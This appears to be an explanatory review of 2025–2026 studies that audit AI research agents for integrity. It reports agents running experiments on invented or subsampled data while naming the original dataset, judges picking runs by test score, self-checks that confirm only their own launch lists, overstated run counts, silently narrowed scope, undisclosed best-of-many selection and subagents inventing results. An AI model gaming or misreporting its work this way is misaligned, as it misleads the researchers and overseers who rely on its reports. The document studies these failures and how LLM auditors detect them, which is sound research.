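Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of the first 1,000 runs, and in 779 of those (82.4%) it took the first four datasets on the list. A random draw of four would produce that set once in 4,845 attempts on average. In the runs without the previous scores, it took the first four in 738 of 927 (79.6%). Because the order was random, this favored neither easy nor hard datasets, but it's a poor way to design an experiment.

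The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in only 350 of its first 1,000 research plans. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 47.1% of its choices, compared with 20% under an even spread. When the researchers removed the previous scores, 308 plans named datasets and the share from the easiest level fell to 18.0%. The scores therefore seem to have caused the preference for the easiest level.

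Testing a method mostly on easy datasets tends to make it look more capable than it is. The system chose the datasets before running anything, so it was not cherry-picking results. Datasets with high previous scores are also not good places to set a record, because they leave less room for improvement. The prompt may have contributed to the choice, because it required the systems to justify their selection partly by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths".

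### Made-up data under the original name

To look for leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. In half of the runs they did this only in the validation and test sets, and in the other half they did it in the training set too. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with all of those and score 80%. A score well above 80% suggests that the program learned from the test labels, because nothing else could tell it which ones had been flipped. Each system did 20 runs, five for each combination of noise level and placement. (The text of the paper says four, but its results list five.)

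The researchers concluded that neither system had trained on the test data. In some runs, though, the systems had replaced the data.

One of Agent Laboratory's runs scored 71%, just above the ceiling of 70%. Its code showed that it used only part of the dataset. In another run, which scored 66%, the system generated its own dataset. The reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Neither run's paper disclosed the change.

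The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs, scoring 80.3%, 97.5% and, three times, 100%. In these runs it had used a sample of the data or made up new data, although the prompt contained a script for loading the full dataset. Its papers sometimes did not mention this. Undark reports that both systems seem to have sometimes run the analysis on an invented dataset but named the original one in the paper.

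A score from an invented dataset still comes from a real run, so reporting it under the original dataset's name is misattribution. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports a stronger claim by Shah, who told a research-integrity conference in Vancouver that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The paper does not show this, and the only motive it cites from the logs is speed. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favors quick solutions with high scores, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

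The paper also conflicts with one of its authors on leakage. It reports that the systems don't look at test data during training, but in a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that they do.

Agent Laboratory often reported bad results. Seven of its 20 test scores were below 54% on a task where random guessing gives 50%, so it was not replacing the data every time an experiment failed.

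The count of seven runs with altered data, out of 40, may be too low. A ceiling can reveal substitute data only if they are easier than the original, and the run that scored 66% on invented data stayed below it. The instructions required a test accuracy but stated that the test labels were withheld, which may have confused the systems.

### Which metric they reported

The third experiment gave the systems two new ways of measuring accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each row a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it, and color-weighted accuracy does the same with colors. If a program is wrong on a row with four different shapes and right on a row with only one, its ordinary accuracy is 1/2 = 50%, but its shape-weighted accuracy is 1/(4 + 1) = 20%.

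Neither metric is better in principle, but the researchers lowered the score on one of them by mislabelling 30% of the test rows that contained either all four shapes or all four colors. When they mislabelled four-color rows, a simple program they wrote as a check got a shape-weighted accuracy of 66.6% and a color-weighted accuracy of 61.6%. A system that chose its metric by score would report only the shape-weighted accuracy.

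Each system did 40 runs, ten for each combination of noise type and order of the metrics in the prompt. When the prompt listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less flattering one. When the prompt listed color-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only shape-weighted accuracy, the more flattering metric, but three runs are too few to infer much from.

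The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs and only shape-weighted accuracy in two. In the other 16, it used neither and reported measures such as F1 (which combines precision and recall) or training loss (the error on the training data). The researchers found no evidence that either system had picked metrics to make its results look better.

The wording of the task might partly explain the substitutions. The instructions were to use "evaluation metrics like" the two new ones, which allows for others, although they later called for results on "the provided metrics".

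### Choosing by the test score

The clearest evidence of bias came from the fourth experiment. In both systems, a language model judges the attempts to decide which one to develop or report. Agent Laboratory's judge gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1, while The AI Scientist v2's judge takes a group of attempts and picks one. Both judges have access to the test scores.

Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects for each system and took five attempts from each project. They chose attempts that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They then copied each group and reversed only the test scores in the copy, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A judge that ignored the test scores should choose the same attempts as before.

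The judge chose ten times from each version of each group, which makes 200 choices per column:

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
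| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Agent Laboratory still chose the attempt with the best training and validation scores more often than any other, but much less often than before. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the worst attempt before, but now did so in 98 of 200 choices (49%). The 200 choices are not independent, because they come from only 20 projects. However, each project contributed ten choices, so the 98 must have come from at least ten different projects.

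The altered attempts pair excellent validation scores with terrible test scores, so a researcher might reasonably suspect a bug and avoid them. That suspicion would be a good reason to investigate, but not to report whichever attempt had the best test score.

The experiment tested only the judges. It did not measure how much this kind of selection raised the scores in finished papers, which depends on the number of attempts and how much their scores varied by chance.

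### How much the best run flatters a method

Suppose a method's true accuracy is 70%, and scores vary by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 5 runs will average about 71.2%, the best of 10 about 71.5%, and the best of 20 about 71.9%.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that their scores follow a normal distribution. For the best of n runs to lie z points above the mean, one run has to land there and the other n − 1 have to land lower. With φ(z) as the normal density and Φ(z) as the probability of a lower score, the expected excess is therefore

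n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

taken over all values of z. It comes to 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20.

A single run has a 16% chance of scoring more than a point above the true accuracy. The chance that at least one run does so is 58% with 5 runs, 82% with 10 and 97% with 20. After that, the best run's margin over the true accuracy grows slowly, and even with 100 runs it is only about 2.5 points.

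The excess matters most in comparisons. If an agent runs an old method once and reports the best of 20 runs of a new one, the new method will look almost two points better on average even if the two are equally good. The reported score will match the one in the log, but the paper will leave out the other 19 scores.

Researchers normally avoid this by choosing a run by its validation score and then measuring that run on the test set. Selection inflates the winner's validation score but not its test score, provided the chance errors in the two sets are independent. This protection fails if the judge has seen the test scores, as it had in both systems. Some attempts are better than others, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. Measuring the winner again on new test data would show how much of the lead is genuine.

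### What an auditor could see

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the four faults in the systems' projects. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own work, so they inserted them by hand. To create leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match.

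The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from Google. It received the task description and a list of warning signs for one fault, and had to say whether the project had that fault. One condition added only the paper, and the other added the paper, logs and code. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | F1, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | F1, with logs and code |
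|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 57.5% | 0.61 | 72.5% | 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 0.46 | 80.0% | 0.81 |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 0.45 | 73.5% | 0.74 |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 0.41 | 70.0% | 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% | 0.48 | 74.0% | 0.75 |

When given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. It caught 32% of the projects with selection by test score. This is unsurprising, because a paper that reports one attempt usually contains no trace of the others.

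The logs and code helped the auditor with every fault. They helped most with leakage, which is directly visible in the code. The auditor received both at once, so the results do not show how much each contributed. The researchers still recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code.

Even with the full record, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. In practice, most papers may not have a given fault. If 100 of 1,000 papers had it, the auditor would catch about 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only about 22% of its warnings would be correct. An editor could use it to choose which papers to look at first, but shouldn't let it decide whether to reject them. A newer model would probably do better.

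The study contains reporting errors. It gives p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, but a rise from 57.5% to 72.5% with 200 projects in each condition gives a p-value of about 0.002. The overall improvement is still far too large to be chance. The printed prompt for detecting selection by test score also ends by asking the auditor about data leakage. If the experiment used that wording, it may have lowered the auditor's score for detecting selection by test score.

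### The developers' replies, and older and newer systems

Two researchers who helped build the systems responded in May 2026, after Shah presented the results in Vancouver. According to NDTV, Agent Laboratory co-developer Samuel Schmidgall told the journal *Science* that the core findings "are worth taking seriously". He added that such systems come with many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-developer of The AI Scientist, said that he and his colleagues do not advocate publishing the systems' output as it is.

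Neither disputed the results in these comments. Their appeal to human oversight is reasonable, but the audit suggests that such oversight takes a lot of work. If a paper contains no sign of the other attempts, a person who reads only the paper will miss them too. The supervisor has to go through the logs and the code, and people want these systems mainly because they save that kind of work.

Earlier errors were cruder and easier to catch. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version of The AI Scientist on film recommendations, using the language model GPT-4o. Five of its 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. Structural faults were also common, such as a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here".

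Some of the errors found in that evaluation were less obvious. One experiment concerned a method that saves energy by testing a model on fewer subsets of the data than usual. The system planned to try two, three, four and five subsets, but its code used two every time. The system also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, so the new one appeared more accurate, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. The AI Scientist's own reviewing module recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious flaws. The evaluation used only one dataset and one starting program.

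Luo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from two systems, and newer systems check more of their own work. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a successor to The AI Scientist that verifies each stage against written criteria. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports on a project co-led by Schmidgall in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Such a ledger could expose a score from invented data if it also identified the dataset behind each file. It would not by itself show that a score was the best of 20 runs, because that score does come from the linked file.

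## 135 follow-up papers checked against their code and logs

Luo and colleagues used an invented puzzle so they could control every detail. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents real research problems in *Into the Unknown*, then checked the 135 resulting papers against their code and logs. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check.

The study came out in October 2026. Its 15 open problems come from ten scientists, most of whom work or used to work at US Department of Energy laboratories. The scientists started from their own papers and proposed follow-ups that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a faster way to choose measurements in an automated experiment. These problems have no known answers to grade against, so the scientists listed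 the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet.

Each of nine agents attempted every problem. All the problems can be solved by computation alone. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet and had no time limit. It had to submit a paper, the code and the execution logs. When an agent ended its session, the researchers restarted it to review its work, until it judged the submission complete or had been restarted five times.

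### Rules disclosed in advance

The task description gave the agents all the conditions that the grader would check, including rules of conduct. In a problem about simulating plasma waves on a quantum chip, for example, the agent had to write a timestamped plan before its validation runs, giving the model, the settings to be tested and the tolerance for agreement with theory. Every planned setting had to appear in the main results. The agent could extend the range of settings later if it disclosed this in the paper, but "silent restatement" was against the rules. It also had to log abandoned attempts, take its comparison values from its own runs, and compute its results instead of typing them into the program.

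These rules cover most of the ways a report can depart from its record, and any agent that broke them had been told about them. Human authors rarely get such a detailed list.

Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and grading criteria from the scientists' notes, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Some edits made a threshold exact. For example, one draft asked for improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions, and the revised version defined the best outcome as a substantial speedup on at least four.

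OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model that was also one of the nine agents, judged each paper together with its code and logs. It graded every paper four times against written criteria, and a criterion counted as passed only if the paper met it in at least three gradings. The criteria were grouped into three gates. The integrity gate covered fabrication, unverifiable claims and mismatches between the paper and the record. The completeness gate covered the required files and sections, and the third gate was the scientist's own bar for a successful follow-up.

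### What strict grading does

Strict grading required a paper to pass every criterion to get through a gate. Lee and colleagues also report a 90% grading, which required it to pass at least 90% of them.

The number of criteria determines how harsh these standards are. In a re-analysis of the released verdicts, Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 integrity criteria across the 135 papers, or about 18 per paper. An agent that had a 98% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, independently of the others, would meet all of them in about 70% of its papers (0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.70). With a 90% chance, it would do so in about 15%.

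With 18 criteria, one failure leaves a paper at 94% and two leave it at 89%. The 90% grading therefore forgives a single failure in a paper of typical length. It's still a demanding standard, and only ten more papers passed the integrity gate under it:

| Agent | Average share of integrity criteria passed | Papers passing all (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% | Papers that disagree with their code |
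|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Strict grading affects the order of the best agents. Under it, GPT-5.6 Sol had more papers pass than Claude Opus 5.5, although it met a slightly smaller share of the criteria. The two tie under the 90% grading. Strict grading makes no difference to the bottom six agents. A typical paper from one of them missed six to eight integrity criteria, so one unlucky verdict can't explain its failure.

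The other two gates together had about 61 criteria per paper. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, passed 84% of these on average, missing about ten per paper. Under strict grading, one of the 135 papers was complete and none reached the scientist's bar. Under the 90% grading, which is more informative here, 15 were complete and 12 reached the bar. The judge recorded a missed scientific target in 83 papers, so the other 52 may have met their targets but failed on something else, such as the method, the analysis or the required records.

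The most common fault was inadequate records, found in 128 of the 135 papers. Some lacked a timestamped plan, for example, or a training log for each seed. These failures count against completeness rather than integrity, but without such files a reader can't check whether the agent chose its threshold before seeing the data.

### Where papers and records disagreed

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven overlapping groups. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Twenty-three submissions had used held-out data during development, 21 had misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported a baseline's results. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

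A paper can fall into several of these groups for the same underlying fault. If the text describes ten runs and the logs contain nine, for instance, the judge could reasonably call it a mismatch or a false claim of completed work. The failure rates for individual criteria separate the faults a little better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues grouped the criteria by what they test:

| What the criterion tests | Share that failed |
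|---|---|
| Whether the paper and code agree | 52% |
| Whether numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| Whether the paper discloses what was held fixed | 32% |
| Whether the agent followed its stated method | 27% |
| Whether claims about completed work are true | 26% |
| Whether the baseline is honest | 8% |
| Whether reporting is selective | 5% |
| Whether results are hard-coded | 1% |

The discrepancies are mostly ordinary. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs record 320. Another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described an "identical schedule" for conditions whose schedules differed, and a fourth described a model term that the final simulation never used.

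Errors like these can still change how a reader interprets a result. If training had not levelled off by epoch 320, someone who trains the model for 400 epochs may get a different score and not know why. These errors differ from invented experiments because the agent usually did something close to what it described. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked a sample of numbers by hand and found that most of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but belonged to another result.

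The 5% figure for selective reporting is probably too low. A judge can check a stated number of epochs against a log, but it can recognize a missing run only if the run left some trace or appeared in the plan. Since nearly all the submissions had inadequate files or records, some selective reporting may have gone unnoticed.

Lee and colleagues write that the 114 failing submissions "are not honest". This claim is stronger than their evidence, because a wrong epoch count does not show what the agent was trying to do. The integrity gate also requires claims to be verifiable, and the judge could mark a criterion as undetermined. On average, the papers did not pass 28% of their integrity criteria, but the judge recorded an outright failure on only 20% of all criteria. Most of the difference is presumably criteria that the judge could not settle. Such criteria may also explain why GPT-6 Astra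 had four failing papers when the seven published groups account for at most two.

### A checker that reported 41 of 41 runs

The agents checked their own work, sometimes at length. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions called kernels, with the setting n at 6 and 7, but the script that launched the experiments included these families only at n = 7.

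The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that all the runs had finished. This program took its list of expected runs from the launch script, which had 41 entries. Since 41 runs had finished, the program reported "41/41" and no missing outputs. It could not detect that the four runs at n = 6 were missing, because they weren't on the list either. If everything on the launch list was also in the plan, the correct count was 41 of 45.

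The program established that no scheduled run had crashed. To establish that the agent had carried out its plan, the program would have had to read the expected runs from the plan itself. The agent kept relying on the 41/41 result in later reviews, so repeating the check did not help.

The same weakness appears in other projects. Claude Opus 4.8 had to test a quantum method on four problems, each with two hardware layouts. It checked only the four combinations with the second layout but recorded a pass for both layouts. It had not run two of the four combinations with the first layout. For those two, it reused values from a related run, arguing that the circuits had to be identical, and explained this in its log of attempts.

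In the problem about choosing measurements, the same model had to repeat each method with ten seeds. For each test function, it counted one run of the grid baseline and ten of each of the others, but it wrote in its log of attempts that every main method had ten seeds. The grid method involves no random choices, so nine more runs would have given the same answer. The false statement doesn't affect the scientific result, but it overstates the number of grid runs.

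Many of the agents' checks covered only the form of the paper. In a chemistry project, Claude Opus 4.8 declared the paper "verified end to end" after searching it for placeholders, missing references and formatting errors. More than 500 steps later, it noticed that a table listed 17 features of the method although the text claimed 27. When it read the finished text from start to end, it found nine substantive errors that its searches had missed. In the same project, while a control experiment was still running, it drafted a sentence about what the experiment had ruled out. The results contradicted the sentence, and the agent corrected it.

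### The audit of 64 trajectories

Lee and colleagues examined 64 trajectories, step-by-step records of an agent's actions, for three behaviors they had named beforehand. In 58 the agent accepted a weak check as proof that it had met a requirement. In 34 it reported a shortfall instead of fixing it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

Claude Opus 5 made the first pass through the trajectories, and three of the researchers then reviewed each of the 192 verdicts (three per trajectory). They all agreed on 156 and settled the other 36 by discussion. The published list contains no trajectories from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three best agents, so the audit provides little evidence about them. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced all six trajectories without a weak check.

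Some habits found in the audit don't make a report unfaithful. In a project on laser beams crossing in a plasma, Claude Opus 4.8 used shortened simulations to save time. It had declared beforehand that they would be acceptable if a measure of their disagreement with the published results was at most 0.30. The disagreement at four test points was 0.14, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.81, so two failed.

The agent then argued that the declared test was wrong because the response depends on the length of the simulated region. It introduced a different comparison, which three of the four points passed. The draft states that the declared test failed at two of four points and gives the worst value. Reporting only the second test would have hidden that the agent changed its criterion after seeing the data. The auditors counted this project among those with weak checks and unrepaired shortfalls, which is reasonable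 as a judgment of whether the simulations were adequate. But the paper's account of the tests matches its record, and readers can decide whether to accept the second test.

### Would another judge agree?

The judge was an OpenAI model and OpenAI's agents did well, so the judge may have favored its own company's work. To check this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, re-grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria.

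The second judge also found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in those by the three agents with open weights (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM), whose developers let anyone download the model. It was more lenient, however, and passed 12 papers on integrity where the first judge had passed 6:

| Developer of the agent | Papers | Criteria failed, OpenAI judge | Criteria failed, Anthropic judge |
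|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The largest drop was for Anthropic's own agents. This could be favoritism, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the only reason for the leniency. A program that traces numbers without a language model also singled out the two OpenAI agents, so their lead is less likely to come only from favoritism.

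The total of 114 failures is much less certain than the order of the groups. The second judge passed five of the six papers that the first had passed, and seven of the 24 that it had failed. At those rates, it would pass about 51 of all 135 papers (21 × 5/6 + 114 × 7/24). This rough projection from a small sample suggests that most papers would still fail, but perhaps 60% instead of 84%.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think it isn't, because both judges were highly consistent on the few papers they graded more than once, but the second judge graded 26 of the 30 only once. In a larger test, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each grade 52 papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same integrity verdict all four times for only 69% of the papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra, which is why they chose GPT-6 Astra. A consistent judge can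 still be wrong, and nobody has checked the disputed criteria by hand to see which of the two is closer to a human expert.

The study's test against human experts does not settle this either, because none of its three questions asked them to compare a paper with its code or logs, which the integrity gate depends on. The scientists who had proposed the problems read papers from three of the agents without knowing which agent had written which. They raised 41 criticisms about whether the papers met the goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. The criteria covered 94% of the 133 weaknesses they would have raised as reviewers, and the judge agreed on 83% of the ones covered. This supports using the criteria to check the conditions that the scientists had set. The match was weaker when the scientists compared the papers with their own originals for quality and impact. The criteria covered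 75% of those 73 criticisms, and the judge agreed on 64% of the ones covered, so Lee and colleagues leave judgments of scientific merit to experts.

### Run length

Agents that ran longer wrote less faithful papers on average. The median running time was 2.3 hours for papers that passed the integrity gate and 9.2 hours for those that failed. Possibly, long projects produce messier records, or the agent loses track of what it did.

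Differences between agents explain the pattern better than running time does. GPT-6 Astra was the fastest agent, with a median of 1.3 hours, and the most accurate, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took 19.5 hours and none of its papers passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the share of integrity criteria passed from the logarithm of the running time. When running time is the only predictor, each doubling of it goes with a drop of about 3.6 percentage points, assuming the logarithm is natural. When the model also accounts for the agent and the problem, the drop shrinks to 0.4 points and could easily be zero.

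Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method, but one passage of their discussion contradicts their main results. There, they write that GPT-5.6 Sol met the most criteria and was the only agent with any papers that passed the integrity gate. In the main results, GPT-6 Astra met the most criteria, and three agents had papers that passed the gate. The passage probably dates from an earlier version with fewer agents.

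### The AutoResearch study

Fei and colleagues had published a similar examination in August 2026. They turned published papers into 100 tasks, telling the agent what was known and what was unresolved but withholding the outcome. Eight systems each attempted every task, producing 800 projects. An AI judge searched the code, data, logs and reports for the team's 45 patterns of failure.

The two studies found similar rates for the most basic mismatches. The code departed from the described method in 72.1% of the AutoResearch projects, compared with 90 of 135 papers (67%) in *Into the Unknown*. In 60.5% of the projects, the report contained claims that could not be traced to anything the agent had run. The nearest equivalent in *Into the Unknown* is the 63% of papers with numbers that contradicted the evidence. The re-analysis figure of 52% for disagreement between paper and code is not directly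 comparable, because it counts criteria instead of papers.

The two studies differ on whether better models will help. Fei and colleagues found unsupported claims at almost the same rate in all eight systems they tested and concluded that stronger models were unlikely to remove them. Those eight did not include the three best agents in the later study, *Into the Unknown*. Only 10 of these three agents' 45 papers disagreed with their code, compared with 80 of 90 for the other six agents. This is good but not decisive evidence against Fei and colleagues' conclusion, because the agents in the later study knew the rules of conduct, and GPT-6 Astra was the judge that found no such disagreement in its own papers.

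The two studies also found very different rates of concealment. Reports overclaimed and concealed negative results in 78.1% of the AutoResearch projects, while *Into the Unknown* found that its criteria for selective reporting failed only 5% of the time. Much of this gap probably comes from different definitions. A report that claims success in its abstract and mentions a failed test only later may count as overclaiming in the first study, but it could satisfy a rule that every planned setting must appear in the results. The requirement to log abandoned attempts may also have led the later agents to disclose more.

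The most common failure in the AutoResearch study was that the agent found a serious flaw, wrote it down and then reported the conclusion unchanged. This happened in 82.5% of the projects. One agent compared ways to forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems, and began its abstract by claiming that a simple, interpretable model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network had barely trained. Its R², the share of the variation it explained, was 0.076, and the agent itself noted that more than 0.6 is typical.

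In the self-review at the end, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a naive forecast, but did neither. The 22.4% is calculated correctly and matches the files, so checking the number alone would not reveal the problem. Someone who reads only the abstract would take it as evidence for the simple model.

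Invented results were less common, and their frequency varied much more between systems. The judge found them in 3 of 100 projects by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. Another case shows that hard-coded results can be difficult to classify. The task was to search for a good setting for a quantum error-correcting code, but the submitted program returned a stored answer unless the user switched on the search. The graded run therefore did no searching, although the search code was real and had probably produced the answer in an earlier session, and a comment in the code explained the arrangement.

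These rates also depend on the judge's accuracy. On 50 projects that human experts had also labelled, 85% of the failures the judge flagged matched the experts' labels, and the judge found 81% of the failures the experts had recorded. Fei and colleagues do not give its accuracy for each kind of failure, so the error in a figure such as 78.1% is unknown. They also warn that limits on time and computing may have contributed to some failures. The agents in *Into the Unknown* largely did not have these limits.

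## Choosing the best run, and saying so or not

The judge in *Into the Unknown* could detect a hidden run only if the run had left a trace. Two other studies from 2026 looked at what agents did with unfavorable results and found nearly opposite behavior. Agents in one study submitted the best of many similar runs and said little about doing so, while agents in the other gave up attractive claims and reported that their ideas had failed.

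### The best run for each dataset

InnovationEval, from the research organization Epoch AI, tests whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people invented. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that they cannot. The agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that the agents' models had never seen. In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) report that recent frontier models achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

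The agents claimed more than the evidence supports. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' account of Owen's findings, the agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that fell outside the scope of the task.

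Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates a result more than picking one run overall. Suppose an agent does ten equally good runs and tests each on four datasets, and every score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point. A run's average over the four datasets has a standard deviation of half a point, so choosing the run with the best average inflates that average by about 0.8 points. Choosing the best run for each dataset inflates all four scores, and therefore their average, by about 1.5 points. The four scores may also come from different runs, in which case no single trained model achieved all of them.

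Picking the best of ten runs can easily raise a score by more than a small real improvement would. If SDPO raised a score by 10 points, 15% of its gain would be 1.5 points, and the agent in this invented example could get that by running an unchanged method ten times and keeping the best score.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues take the InnovationEval result as a hint that misattribution may be common. Selective reporting seems the better label, because a best score does come from the run and dataset it is reported for, and the reader just isn't shown the other scores. Reporting the best score becomes misattribution if the write-up presents it as the method's average.

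This is more serious than a mistyped number of epochs, because an agent that noted in its transcript that it was choosing among runs can't have left this out through ignorance. It may still have thought the choice unimportant, and a passing mention is more consistent with that than with an attempt to hide it. Either way, a reader who misses the mention will credit the new technique with gains that came from luck.

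### Two papers that reported failure

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote them then graded the agents' work as if reviewing for such a conference. These graders had spent months on the same questions, but they knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach.

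One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to design a detector for tabular foundation models, which are general models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector was supposed to warn when new data differ from the data the model is relying on.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions through OpenClaw, a program for running agents. For each project, it had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for experiments. It could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF, and to three outside AI reviewing tools.

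In the personas project, the agent had planned to report that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviors, but it dropped this claim after an early test showed no effect. It later compared its method with a competing method that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new main claim. Near the end, it tried one more method in a nine-hour test on three GPUs. That method also failed, and the agent recorded the failure.

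In the detector project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. When a repeat on a second model seemed to reverse this conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agent had committed. They found no evidence that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. It had also written a single script to reproduce every result, though the surrounding files were badly organized. Members of the team write in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they spent more than a hundred hours on the logs.

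The result was cleaner than the team had expected. Before seeing any results, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agent would cherry-pick results or try different analyses until one looked significant. Four expected it to misreport or lie about whether an experiment had succeeded.

### Why the authors still rejected them

The personas paper received a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand and had barely justified its small training set. He also thought one of the paper's measures might be circular. He wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

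This is compatible with what the log review found. An agent can choose its traits or tests after seeing some results and then describe those choices accurately, which produces a faithful report of a weak experiment. The agent's own AI reviewer had similarly criticized the traits as hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case".

Viet Nguyen's criticism of the detector paper is harder to reconcile with the log review. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model and concluded that the model contained no useful signal, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". The AI reviewer had warned here too that six hand-designed statistics were not enough to show that. If the paper still drew the conclusion, it claimed more than its experiments supported, even though the claim was negative.

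Kirgis and colleagues would not have counted this as misconduct in their review. They were looking for reward hacking, which means getting a good grade by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task, and they limited it to papers that win a high score with a marketable but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar. It can mislead readers, since a researcher who believes that no detector can work may not look for one.

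Both graders also found the papers very hard to read. Africa called the one he graded "dense and heavily hedged", to the point that it obscured what the agent had done. When reviewers questioned the soundness of the work, the agents had mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. This kept the papers honest in a narrow sense, but a reader could miss an important caveat among dozens of minor ones.

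The log review also found that in one run, the agent committed an access token, which works like a password, to the project's repository. In five cases, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had explicit instructions to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught all five before the final draft. Without those instructions, some of the false results might have ended up in the papers.

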